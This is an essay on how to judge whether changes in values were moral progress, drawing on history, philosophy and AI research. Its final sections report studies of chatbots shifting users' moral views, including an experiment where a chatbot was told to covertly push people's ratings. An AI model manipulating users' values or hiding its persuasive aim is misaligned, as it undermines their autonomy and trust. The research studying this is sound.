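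Several hundred thousand enslaved people fled to the Union army's lines during the American Civil War. Their flight is better evidence than later opinions because it shows what they wanted by standards they had formed under slavery, before freedom could change them. Seventy years later, government interviewers recorded the memories of more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people. Some spoke warmly of the old days, but most had been children under slavery, many were very poor when interviewed, and the interviewer was often a white neighbour.

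Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who help to change their own values. A student who is bored by classical music takes a course in it because she hopes to love it. She can't yet see its full value, but she senses that her taste is missing something. If people recorded such feelings before a change in values, those records link the old values to the new. A duellist who wished he could stop caring about insults, for example, already aspired to a different standard. But people can also aspire to bad things, and a boy of the duellist's class would have worked hard at learning to care about insults.

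### Whose earlier standards count

The phrase "the standards of the time" hides disagreement among people who lived then. In the late eighteenth century, roughly nine-tenths of Jamaica's population was enslaved, so a claim about what Jamaicans thought of slavery should mostly describe what enslaved people thought. Writers who say slavery was acceptable by the standards of its day usually mean the standards of the people who owned the printing presses and sat in the assembly.

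Enslaved people held differing views of slavery, and they could want their own freedom without opposing slavery itself. The Maroons of Jamaica, descendants of people who had escaped, agreed by treaty in 1739 to hand over new runaways. Olaudah Equiano bought his own freedom in 1766 and ten years later helped to choose slaves for a plantation. He later became a leading campaigner against the slave trade.

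It is safer to report whether a change was a gain by each group's standards than to rely on the majority's or the victims' alone, because a majority can be cruel and people who gain by a change naturally approve of it. Abolition was a gain by the standards of the people it freed and by the professed standards of most Christians who didn't own slaves. It was also a gain by the professed standards of many owners, though they would not have said so. Few changes are gains by the standards of so many groups. The decline of honour, for example, looks different to a nobleman, to his wife and to a tradesman he could once have beaten without being challenged to a duel.

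### Reading old standards without rewriting them

Everything so far assumes that we can know what earlier people valued. But we might read a seventeenth-century sermon about liberty, give the word our own meaning, and conclude that the preacher agreed with us. MacIntyre's own theory makes this worry serious because, as Lutz explains, MacIntyre denies that anyone can describe the facts from outside every tradition.

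Historians can test their readings of a past person's views. A historian could read half of a preacher's surviving sermons, predict what he would have said about a particular case, and compare her prediction with a sermon she hasn't seen. If she keeps predicting modern opinions that he did not hold, she is reading modern values into his work. The test works only for people who left enough text, and only on questions they addressed.

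Some AI researchers have tried to build models that stand in for people of the past. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, a present-day language model, on that century's text, which gave them 18 models. They then scored models on 19 dimensions of value, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews. Their text reflects some known history, since the prominence of religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls sharply after the seventeenth.

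We could ask the model of the 1700s about abolition, but there are reasons to distrust the answer. The model was built from Llama 3, which had been trained on an enormous amount of modern writing before any old text was added, so a humane reply may reflect twenty-first-century values. Qiu and colleagues also used modern conversations to teach the models to follow instructions, though they selected ones they considered free of moral preferences. Nearly all the historical documents are in English. Based on their figures for the number and average length of documents, about 69% of the material is legal text, in which enslaved people appear mostly as property.

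*ProgressGym* also sets tasks in which an AI system must anticipate moral progress. Qiu and colleagues compare the system's values with those of the nine centuries and add up nine scores. The first score is the system's closest match with any century, the second is its closest match with any century from the fourteenth onwards, and so on until only the twenty-first remains. A system that matches the twenty-first century gets full marks on all nine scores, while one that matches the thirteenth is sure of full marks only on the first. The total measures how well a system predicts where values went. Using it to measure progress repeats the mistake of the judge in generation 40, because recent values would score higher even if values had followed a random walk.

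Models trained without any modern text avoid the first of these problems, because they can't pick up opinions from it. In late 2025 a group including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth described Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on text written before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. But 1913 is much too late for a question about what people thought before abolition, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1700 to train a capable model. Any such model can also show only what writers of the period were likely to write.

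### Asking whether a move made someone wiser

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans how an AI system should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that participants agreed the second was wiser in a particular situation.

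This is close to Taylor's idea, because participants judge a move instead of scoring each value separately. It could also show whether people see a gain in only one direction. They do if they say that a parent who went from demanding obedience to encouraging curiosity grew wiser, but that a parent who went the other way did not. If they approve of both stories, they may just be responding to how well the stories are told, which matters here because a language model wrote them.

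About 89% of participants thought the resulting graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. That is encouraging for using this method to decide what an AI system should do now. But all 500 participants lived after printing, abolition and the decline of honour, so their agreement can't show that those changes were gains. Their answers could help in judging later changes. Someone in 2100 will be able to check whether the values of her own time would have looked wise to people in 2024, at least on the questions the study covered.

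## Judging a change by its effects on needs, cooperation and survival

We can also judge a value change by what it did to people's lives, provided we pick results that people on both sides of the change had reason to care about. People with different values often have reason to care about the same results, such as hunger, early death or the end of a feud. A nobleman of 1700 and a modern European would disagree about honour, for example, but neither would want his son to die in a duel over a card game.

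Writers disagree about which results should count when judging a change in values. Some look at whether the change solved a problem people had living together. Others look at how well off it left people and whom it included, or at whether a population with the new values can last.

### Solving problems without a final goal

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that morality began when our ancestors learned to follow rules that reduced what he calls altruism failures. They lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably. One would take food that another needed, for example, and they would fight. According to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, Kitcher thinks that these failures were common and harmful, and that our ancestors shared the problem with chimpanzees and bonobos. Kitcher dates both the problem and its remedy to about 50,000 years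 ago, but Braddock and Rosenberg argue in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* (2012) that the history of morals starts well before that.

On this view, people make moral progress when they repair further failures of concern. They don't need to know where they are heading, just as someone can improve a house by fixing a leak without knowing what a perfect house would be. A change to the rules counts as progress if it overcomes a failure and people still have good reason to keep it as they learn more and revise their other rules. American campaigners against alcohol were responding to a real problem, since many men drank their wages and beat their wives. But the ban they won in 1920 enriched gangsters, and the country repealed it in 1933.

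Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes how Kitcher later used historical cases to work out a method for finding moral problems and justified solutions to them. He recommends listening to complaints, especially those the rest of society ignores. In England, men could go to prison for having sex with men until Parliament partly lifted the ban in 1967. Most people had dismissed these men's complaints as special pleading by criminals. The threat of prison has since gone, and hardly anyone who understands what it was like wants it back, so by this measure the change was progress. As with the alarm about radio, we have to check that the cause of a complaint has gone, not just the complaint.

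Kitcher also discusses people who don't complain because they have accepted society's low opinion of them. A girl in 1850 who believed that studying would ruin her health saw no reason to protest. A record of complaints is no use in her case, so we would have to ask what she would have wanted if she had known that studying was harmless.

It is less clear what morality is supposed to repair. Suppose a village is peaceful because its landowners ignore the hunger only of a servant caste too weak to cause trouble. The village has no problem to solve if the purpose of morality is to avoid the social costs of altruism failures, but it does if the purpose is to end the failures themselves. Critics complain that Kitcher moves between these two purposes. He needs the second to condemn the village, but his history of quarrelsome ancestors mainly supports the first.

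Even if morality had a single purpose at the start, it acquired others. Rottschaefer (2012), who accepts much of Kitcher's history, describes a conflict between morality's original task of remedying altruism failures and its later task of achieving richer forms of individual and social well-being. Private property, for example, helped some people to live better but also made it easier for them to ignore their neighbours. Anyone judging whether such a change was progress must decide which purpose matters more, and can't settle that from the history of how morality began.

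David Hume warned against inferring what ought to be from what is. Braddock and Rosenberg think Kitcher can avoid this mistake only if moral progress continues over the very long run, which they doubt. Anyone judging a recent change also has to guess whether it will last. Even then, how long a practice lasted doesn't settle whether adopting it was progress. Prohibition was repealed after 13 years, while slavery lasted for thousands of years.

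### Well-being and whom it covers

*How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (Luco, 2019) connects progress with well-being. Luco begins with social dilemmas, in which people who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off. In a fishing village, for instance, each crew gains by catching more, but together they empty the bay. Luco holds that moral facts are facts about what would impartially promote the well-being of the people in such a situation. In the village, these would be facts about fish and families, so they can have ordinary effects. The catch collapses, families go hungry, and they demand limits that apply to every boat.

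Luco argues that facts of this kind plausibly cause some progressive changes, and that this fits research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements. He so avoids Huemer's difficulty with moral properties that have no physical effects. He can also answer Cofnas's claim that people resist abuse whatever the moral facts are. If moral facts concern well-being, people who resist abuse are responding to at least some of them.

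However, an aristocrat who thinks rank matters more than well-being could accept this whole history, including the claim that misery caused the revolution, and still deny that misery makes an arrangement wrong. Political movements also tend to serve the people who can organise them, so they may be far from impartial.

Whether a change looks like progress can depend on whose well-being is counted. LSE's *Moral progress a controversial yet important idea* points to large gains in comfort, material well-being and education over the past century, but lists the growing number of factory-farmed animals among its caveats. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for each person alive. Suppose each person gains 1 unit of well-being from cheap meat and each of the ten animals loses *x* units. The gain outweighs the loss only if *x* is less than 0.1, and leaving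 animals out of the judgment amounts to setting *x* to zero.

We have to separate better lives from better values. In *Moral progress*, Lumer distinguishes improvements in the world, judged by social well-being, from improvements in moral rules and conduct.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, refuse to tie moral progress to any single function. They think one particularly important type is the growth of inclusive moralities, which give standing to people whom earlier moralities left out. To judge progress, they prefer modest comparisons with the present, and they regard even those as open to revision. They don't measure progress by distance from an ideal society, because an ideal that resembles our own society probably shares its faults, and we know too little about a very different one to say whether it would be good to live in.

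They also explain why people who benefit from an unequal society are poor judges of it. Alexis de Tocqueville quotes a letter from a French aristocrat, an affectionate grandmother, to her daughter. After some family news, she mentions that the authorities have broken a tax protester on the wheel and will hang others, and approves of the example this sets. The victims lived near her family's estate. Inequality also produces misleading evidence. If a society keeps women out of school, few women will show that they can do mathematics, and people will take this as proof that they can't.

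Buchanan and Powell conclude that people can best judge whether human rights are progress once those rights are partly in force. This is close to the standpoint problem, because it treats people whom the change has shaped as the best judges of it, and a conqueror could say the same about his new religion. The example of schooling is less open to this objection, because people who opposed teaching mathematics to girls expected the girls to fail, and their own expectation proved wrong.

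Inclusive moralities can also become less inclusive. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution left people with flexible dispositions. People who live in safety and plenty are able to care about outsiders, but they tend to exclude them when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack. False signs can have the same effect, as when a government describes a minority as vermin. A population that welcomes strangers in good times may therefore be doing so more because of luck than good values, and we learn more about its values from how it treats strangers during an epidemic.

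### Whether institutions push values upwards

If inclusion depends so much on circumstances, it needs some protection when they get worse. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer thinks that institutions provide this protection, and he locates moral progress more in them than in individual minds. Each generation learns most of its morality from the last, and he argues that what gets passed on is filtered in ways that favour improvement. For example, new knowledge discredits a prejudice, or a few people try another way of living and show that an old rule was unnecessary. Institutions then preserve the improvement. A clerk who dislikes immigrants must still register their children if the law says so, and the next clerk learns to do the same.

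Like Kitcher, Sauer doesn't think progress requires an end point. He claims that change is biased towards improvement, and illustrates this with Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". Slavery fits this remark poorly, since it lasted for several thousand years. Institutions also preserve bad practices as well as good ones. For generations, courts in the southern United States enforced slavery, and their clerks learned how to administer it.

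Sauer's list of types of progress goes beyond the inclusion that Buchanan and Powell emphasize. It covers well-being, equality, liberty and better compliance with norms, and it includes contractions of the circle of moral status as well as expansions. This answers the complaint in *The Narrowing Circle* that people have stopped caring about gods and graves, since some of those changes may be progress. But if the circle can either grow or shrink as part of progress, we can't measure progress by the circle's size, and we need another reason for saying who belongs inside it.

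### Values that a population can survive

Robin Hanson, who thinks wealth explains most of the spread of liberal values, is much less confident that institutions will correct mistakes. In *Our Big Oops*, he judges values by whether cultures that hold them will last. He writes that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, constantly tested by war, famine and disease. Neighbouring cultures soon replaced any that adopted a harmful norm.

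Hanson thinks this process has nearly stopped working for the norms that individuals find hard to change on their own. Peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single global elite culture. Cultures rarely die out now, because people are rich, healthy and at peace. Conditions also change faster, and activists change norms mostly for reasons unrelated to survival.

A toy model shows how weaker selection and faster change combine. Let x be the distance between a culture's norms and those that would best help it survive. In each generation selection removes a share c of x, and then a random step of typical size s is added. In the long run, the typical distance is

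s / √(1 − (1 − c)²)

If selection removes a fifth of the distance per generation, the result is about 1.7s. If it removes a hundredth, the result is about 7.1s. Doubling the step size doubles either result. Without selection, the distance can grow without limit, as in the random walk.

Hanson uses "drift" more widely than the model does. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*, he applies it to any change that isn't explained by selection or by an evolved response to circumstances. Such change can be predictable, like the return to forager values that he suspects wealth brings. He compares nations with companies, whose cultures usually decay even though managers have strong reasons to prevent it. Industries improve mostly because good companies replace bad ones, but the world has no other global culture to replace the current one.

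He therefore distrusts the morals that recent generations have handed down. The winners of past fights over values naturally have stories about why everyone should be glad they won. He has no strong opinion about any single change, but he guesses that a thousand unchecked changes add up to something bad. He also thinks the present speed of change is new, so he is not reassured by the argument that values have always changed and things have worked out.

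This is a serious objection to anyone who treats past survival as a guarantee. But the guess about a thousand changes depends on the old norms being well suited to present conditions. Peasant norms survived famine and invasion, but some may suit a rich and peaceful country badly.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes one of Hanson's talks, tracing his argument from weak selection to falling birth rates, but its writer is confused about why this is a problem. Hanson's answer is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This makes survival a means to other goals, and only for people whose goals depend on a lineage. Values can also spread by teaching. The Catholic priesthood has lasted for centuries although priests have had few acknowledged children, but it recruits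 from families who do have children. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy of all its members, have almost died out.

Values can also survive without being good. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had given up war, and in 1835 invaders killed or enslaved them, so selection favoured the invaders. Hanson himself says that reviving poverty, war and disease might get selection working again, but that the harm would obviously be severe. He would have no reason to mention that harm if survival were all that mattered.

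### Smaller families and women's wider choices

The United Nations estimates that women had an average of about five children in the 1950s and about 2.3 in 2023. Part of this fall required no change in values, because contraception let couples have the smaller families they already wanted. But many people also stopped thinking of a large family as a duty and came to believe that a woman may decide for herself whether to marry, study or take a job.

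There is good evidence that this change solved a problem. In 1915 the Women's Co-operative Guild in Britain published 160 letters from working women about motherhood. The women described one pregnancy after another, miscarriages, and going without food so that their children could eat. They wrote before most of the change happened, and women who can plan their pregnancies no longer have the same cause for complaint. Kitcher counts the expansion of women's opportunities among his main examples of progress.

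A more recent complaint is that people have fewer children than they want. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans said on average that 2.7 children were ideal for a family, while American women were having about 1.6. The 2.7 figure is an ideal for families in general, not a measure of personal plans, but the gap suggests that the complaint is true of some people. If the obstacle is the price of housing or childcare, judging by effects on needs is a reason to remove that obstacle, but not to take women's choices away again.

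The change also looks good when judged by the well-being of living people. Fewer pregnancies mean fewer deaths in childbirth, and parents can spend more on each child. The result is less certain if we count people who might have lived. In an invented example, one future has 10 billion people with a well-being of 6 each, and another has 6 billion with 8 each. People in the smaller population are better off on average, but their total well-being is lower, at 48 billion compared with 60 billion. Philosophers disagree about whether the average or the total matters, and the women of 1915 and their great-granddaughters can't settle that question by describing their own lives.

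Some related changes may have unintentionally hurt people. Buchanan and Powell mention the norm against unmarried women having children. They allow that where poor single mothers get little support, keeping the norm could be better all things considered, even if abandoning it seems like an improvement.

The results are most mixed when a change is judged by its effects on survival. A population with low death rates needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, so a fall from five to two does it hardly any harm. The effects of further falls compound quickly. At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and the fifth generation of descendants is 13% the size of the original. At South Korea's 2023 rate of 0.72, the third generation would be about 4%.

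Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. He thinks small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, would take over within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right, since 15 doublings in 300 years would turn today's 400,000 or so Amish into 13 billion. But this assumes that their birth rate stays the same and their children remain Amish throughout, even as they become the majority. Most of the world's peasants also had large families, but their descendants stopped having them.

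The three measures therefore agree about much of the change. A fall from five births per woman to two rarely forces a choice between mothers' lives and the survival of the population. The measures disagree when births stay well below two. Judged by people's complaints, the change may still be progress, with some new problems to solve, and judging by average well-being may lead to the same conclusion. By Hanson's measure, the same values are failing. Even then, it isn't clear that women would have to give up their wider choices. Sweden has a larger share of women in paid work than Italy or South Korea and a higher birth rate than either, though its rate is also well below 2.1.

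### The choice of what to measure

Someone who judges a change by how many mothers die, or by how many descendants people leave, has made a value judgement before collecting any data. The Blog of the APA separates the question of what would make something moral progress from the question of whether it happened, and we can use statistics to answer only the second. Federico Bina similarly argues that we can describe changes in moral thinking without approving of them, but that calling them progress is a positive evaluation, which needs some basis.

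Moore's question about helping applies to each of these results. A tyrant could remove the causes of every complaint by giving people a drug that left them content with anything. More inclusion is not obviously better if it means restoring legal protection to the god Pan, nor is more survival if the survivors are the people who invaded the Chatham Islands.

*A Working Definition of Moral Progress* suggests measuring a proxy for moral progress. Philosophers dispute whether pain is just a state of the nervous system, but nearly all of them agree that certain nervous states reliably accompany it, which is enough for doctors to work with. Perhaps people with rival moral theories can likewise agree on something that reliably accompanies progress, even if they disagree about what progress is. This helps where the theories already agree, as they do about abolition. But doctors could learn which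 nervous states accompany pain because patients told them when it hurt. The rival theories disagree about whether the shift to smaller families was progress, so there is no agreed answer to check the proxy against.

In his doctoral thesis, Bina proposes people's agency and autonomy as a particularly reliable proxy for progress. By that measure, women's wider choices are plainly progress. But many people rank a woman's autonomy so highly because of this change. A villager from before the change who thought marriage and children were duties would say that Bina had assumed his conclusion. Bina's standard may still be right, but it is not independent of the change it is used to judge.

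A few results pass the four checks on independence. People wanted mothers to survive childbirth long before birth rates fell, and they want it in places where families are still large. People who regret the fall in birth rates want it too, and people would very probably want it if birth rates had never fallen. The same is true of having enough to eat, escaping violence, and the survival of one's own people. Having more descendants than the neighbours doesn't pass, because the neighbours lose by it.

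Modern families do well on most of these measures, but families can do well on them while holding very different values. Suppose a woman in a devout village has five healthy children and never wanted a profession, while her cousin in the city is a lawyer with one healthy child. Both women survived childbirth and eat well, and neither has lost a child, yet each thinks the other has missed what matters most in life.

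## Judging a change by how it came about

We may be able to compare the two cousins by asking how each came to want the life she has, without deciding whose life is better. Suppose the villager tried a year at a school in the city and chose to go home, while the lawyer's father burned a suitor's letters and told her every evening that mothers waste their minds. Until we knew more, we would have better reason to trust the villager's sense of what matters than the lawyer's. If their histories were swapped, we would have better reason to trust the lawyer's.

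We can judge a value change in the same way, by asking whether the process that produced it tends to leave people with better values, rather than whether the new values look good to us. People who disagree about marriage and careers may still agree that burning someone's letters is a bad way to settle the matter. Debunking arguments use a belief's history only to attack it, but here a good history can also count in favour of a change.

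### Good changes from unreliable processes

Daniel Kokotajlo drew this distinction in his exchange with Holden Karnofsky. He was willing to call the growing acceptance of homosexuality a good change. But a process that produces a good change in one situation may produce a bad one in another, so he wanted to know which processes he could trust. If he learned that a future society had reached a conclusion through a process he trusted, he would move a long way towards that conclusion himself.

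To show how a good change might come from an unreliable process, he sketched a model in which ideas compete for followers. An idea may spread because it sounds good and feels good to believe, because it helps people solve physical problems such as growing crops, because it makes people happier in general, or because it leads them to have more children. He supposed that sounding good mattered much less than the other reasons in small farming villages, but that it matters much more in a rich society, where people gain status by saying things that sound good.

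Suppose we give each idea two invented scores, one for how good it sounds and one for its practical results, and it spreads if their weighted total is above zero. The idea that parents should accept their gay sons scores +2 for sound. It scores −1 for results if, as Kokotajlo supposed for the sake of the model, hostility to gay people had led families to have more children. The idea that no apprentice bridge-builder should fail his exam also scores +2, since failing people seems unkind, and −1, since some bridges will fall down. A village gives sound a weight of 1 and results a weight of 3, so both ideas score 2 − 3 = −1 and die out. A rich city gives sound a weight of 3 and results a weight of 1, so both score 6 − 1 = 5 and spread. The same process makes the city kinder to gay people and its bridges less safe. We therefore can't tell which change was good from the fact that both ideas spread.

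Kokotajlo's deeper worry was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. How good an idea sounds may be a fairly good guide to whether it is good, until people start designing ideas to sound good. He said he had made the model up on the spot and that it was probably wrong in many ways. He also admitted that he didn't know which processes were trustworthy, or what had caused past changes such as the acceptance of homosexuality.

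### Signs that a process is untrustworthy

The philosopher Bernard Williams was concerned with rulers who defend their power by pointing out that their subjects accept it. In the essays published as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he holds that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. One way to apply this, which he discusses in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), is to ask whether the subjects would keep their belief if they learned how they came by it. Suppose a landlord secretly pays the village priest, who teaches the tenants that God wants them to pay their rent without complaint. If the tenants found out about the payments, many of them would reconsider what the priest had taught them.

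Williams's principle doesn't apply to the hospitable valley, because an epidemic changed its values and no ruler was trying to justify anything. The principle can also apply too broadly. A democratic state runs schools that teach children to value democracy, so the state's power helps to produce their acceptance of it. To treat that case differently from the landlord's, we would need another criterion, such as whether pupils can hear arguments against democracy without being punished.

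Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't get. For example, a woman from a town where no school admits girls may say that she never cared for books. Elster distinguishes these adaptive preferences from preferences that people form by learning or by deliberately training themselves to be content. If the woman's interest in books comes and goes as schools open and close to girls, she is probably adapting. Someone who has tried life both with and without schooling and settled on one is less likely to switch back and forth.

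Elster's criterion does not apply to a rich heir who has learned to despise his servants. Nobody closed any options to him, so his contempt can't be an adjustment to having few.

The heir is closer to the cases that interest the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she uses Britain's abolition of slavery to argue that power distorts the moral thinking of those who have it. Slaveholders and their friends could discuss slavery sincerely for years and keep concluding that it was acceptable. The people they harmed had to use testimony, protest and resistance to force them to take other claims seriously. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, which made it much harder to say that they were content, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. Emancipation tested the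 planters' prediction that freed people would not work.

By this criterion, we should distrust any change that the powerful made by talking only to each other. But people who have suffered a real wrong can campaign for a bad remedy. Many of the Americans who campaigned against alcohol were women whose husbands drank, so Prohibition meets the criterion about as well as some much better reforms. Anderson could reply that Americans learned from Prohibition and repealed it, but that means we can't judge the change by who asked for it.

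Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change in a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem* (2023). For her, legitimacy depends on how much, and in what way, a process interferes with people's ability to correct their course. By this standard, a cult that cuts recruits off from their friends and treats doubt as a sin changes their values illegitimately. Ammann worries that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and could also prevent legitimate ones, for example by holding people to the preferences they already have.

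Her criterion is weakest for changes that people could easily reverse but no longer want to. For example, a man joins a friendly online group whose jokes about foreigners get slightly crueller every month. He is free to leave and still reads other things, but after two years he sees nothing that needs correcting.

Even a process that meets all these criteria may be no better than chance at selecting good values. The epidemic in the valley didn't serve a ruler, limit anybody's options or stop the survivors from reconsidering, but it had no tendency to favour the better value. To trust a process, we need some reason to think it does have that tendency.

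### Whether reasoning changes many minds

Reasoning is the obvious example of a process that could make a change in values progress. In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that people make moral progress when they learn from better information that they are treating similar cases differently. For instance, a man who learns that women do well in demanding jobs may see that he no longer has an excuse for barring them.

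Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, distinguish two ways in which reasoning could cause such progress. It does so directly if enough people reason their way to better beliefs to change society as a whole. It does so indirectly if only a few people change their minds by reasoning, and their conclusions then spread through prestige, legal pressure or conformity. Huemer's account, in which others follow unusually clear-sighted reformers, is largely indirect, while Kumar and Campbell defend a direct account.

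As evidence that reasoning changes minds, Kumar and Campbell cite experiments on invented dilemmas in which someone can save five people, but one other person will die as a result. In one experiment, participants who first judged a case of pushing a person to his death rated a later case, in which the death was a side effect, about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. Rehren and Blunden object that there are other explanations for this difference, and that a half-point shift is much smaller than giving up the belief that slavery is just. Small shifts might add up if people reasoned often and the shifts lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured how often people reason or whether the shifts last.

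The historical evidence has different problems. To show that new information led people to reason their way to racial equality, we would need to know that the same individuals first acquired the information and then changed their moral views. We would also have to rule out that something else, such as rising incomes or a wish to fit in, caused both. Rehren and Blunden know of no past case for which anyone has such records. Emotion is also a serious rival explanation, since research on contact between groups suggests that contact reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether reasoning directly causes moral progress, though they don't argue that it works indirectly instead.

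The answer matters because it determines how much we can learn from the number of people who accept a new value. Suppose 1,001 people each think a question through independently, with a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, by a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If one person thinks it through and the other thousand copy her, the majority will be right only 55% of the time. If five people think it through and everyone else adopts the view that most of the five hold, the majority will be right 59% of the time.

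If reasoning directly leads people to accept a new value, wide acceptance can be strong evidence for it. This assumes that people do better than chance on moral questions and that they reason independently. If a thousand readers weigh the same one-sided pamphlet, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

If reasoning works indirectly, we should look at the few who did the reasoning and at how their conclusion spread. Prestige can help spread almost any view. It helped both abolitionists with friends in Parliament and Senator Calhoun, who called slavery a positive good. Laws can make people conform, but they sometimes also give people experience of the alternative. After Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, support for the ban rose sharply among smokers. They may have discovered that they liked clean air, or adapted to a rule they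 couldn't change.

For most past changes, we don't know how many people reasoned their way to the new value and how many followed others, so we often can't judge the process. By contrast, written records of conversations with AI systems often survive.

### Moral learning in conversations with a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had another Claude model classify the conversations, after checking its ratings against human ratings on a test set.

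They first rated how far users let the assistant make value judgements for them. In one example they rated harmless, a user asks what a good person would do about a friend in an abusive relationship. The assistant asks what worries her, and she works out her own answer. A severe case would be a user who asks more than forty times whether he is a good person, or who says he trusts the assistant's judgement over his own on divorce, parenting and politics.

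Handing over a judgement does not show that anyone's values were distorted, so the classifier used a separate rule for distortion. It could answer "yes" only if the user had taken on a moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the assistant's influence. Without clear evidence, the answer was "unknown". The rule excluded "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the assistant's view, makes it part of her own outlook, and feels that it represents her values, even if she has changed her position. It also excluded users who changed a moral view because the assistant corrected a factual mistake.

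They used similar methods for distorted beliefs about reality, and for actions that didn't fit the user's values. These are the shares of all conversations:

| What might be distorted | Severe potential for distortion | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

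Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion. Users who handed over value judgements to at least a moderate degree nearly always asked outright for a verdict and rarely argued with it.

The empty cell in the table is largely a result of the rule. For beliefs about reality, the researchers could count a user who had become convinced of an invented conspiracy, because the belief was false whether or not he regretted it, and most such users still believed. For values, they had no agreed list of errors, so they had to rely on regret instead. This misses any user whom the assistant has completely won over, because he has no regrets. Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no cases is not evidence that there were none, since they could detect regret only if the user expressed it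 in the same conversation.

The rule can also classify a good change as distortion. Suppose an assistant persuades an official that taking bribes is wrong. His colleagues mock him, and he later complains that the assistant talked him into a childish morality that was never his. His change meets both conditions for distortion. The researchers also treat "I've decided" as a sign of real learning and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion, but people often say they were convinced when they have just heard a good argument.

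Users' approval is no better a guide. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The set also included some conversations with distorted value judgements or actions, which received a smaller share than average. But conversations are only counted in those two categories if the user has regrets, so we would expect those users to be unhappy.

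### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In ordinary conversations we can't see what a user would have thought without the assistant. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

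For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the person's rating. It was instructed to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and not reveal what it was doing. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, the control condition, a chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs.

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
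|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report these shifts as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. For the stricter ratings, they give 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later (2.07 in their abstract). For the more lenient ratings, they give 0.83 and 1.05. The shifts were large enough to matter, but there is no good evidence for their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. If we divide each shift by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings, a common way to calculate d, we get 0.95 at both times for the stricter ratings, and 0.58 and 0.69 for the more lenient ones. The differences between the second and third ratings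 were also not statistically significant.

It is also less certain than the title suggests that the changes lasted. People who happen to give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, and the chatbot always pushed in that same direction. When small talk followed a scenario instead, high ratings barely moved at first, which supports the immediate effect, but they had fallen significantly by the third rating. Comparing persuaded ratings with equally high control ratings over the full two weeks would better test whether the changes lasted, but Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

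The experiment also lacked a condition in which a chatbot discussed the scenario without taking a side. Five minutes of thinking about why a manager might favour a relative could moderate anyone's judgement, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the persuasion rather than the participants' own reflection.

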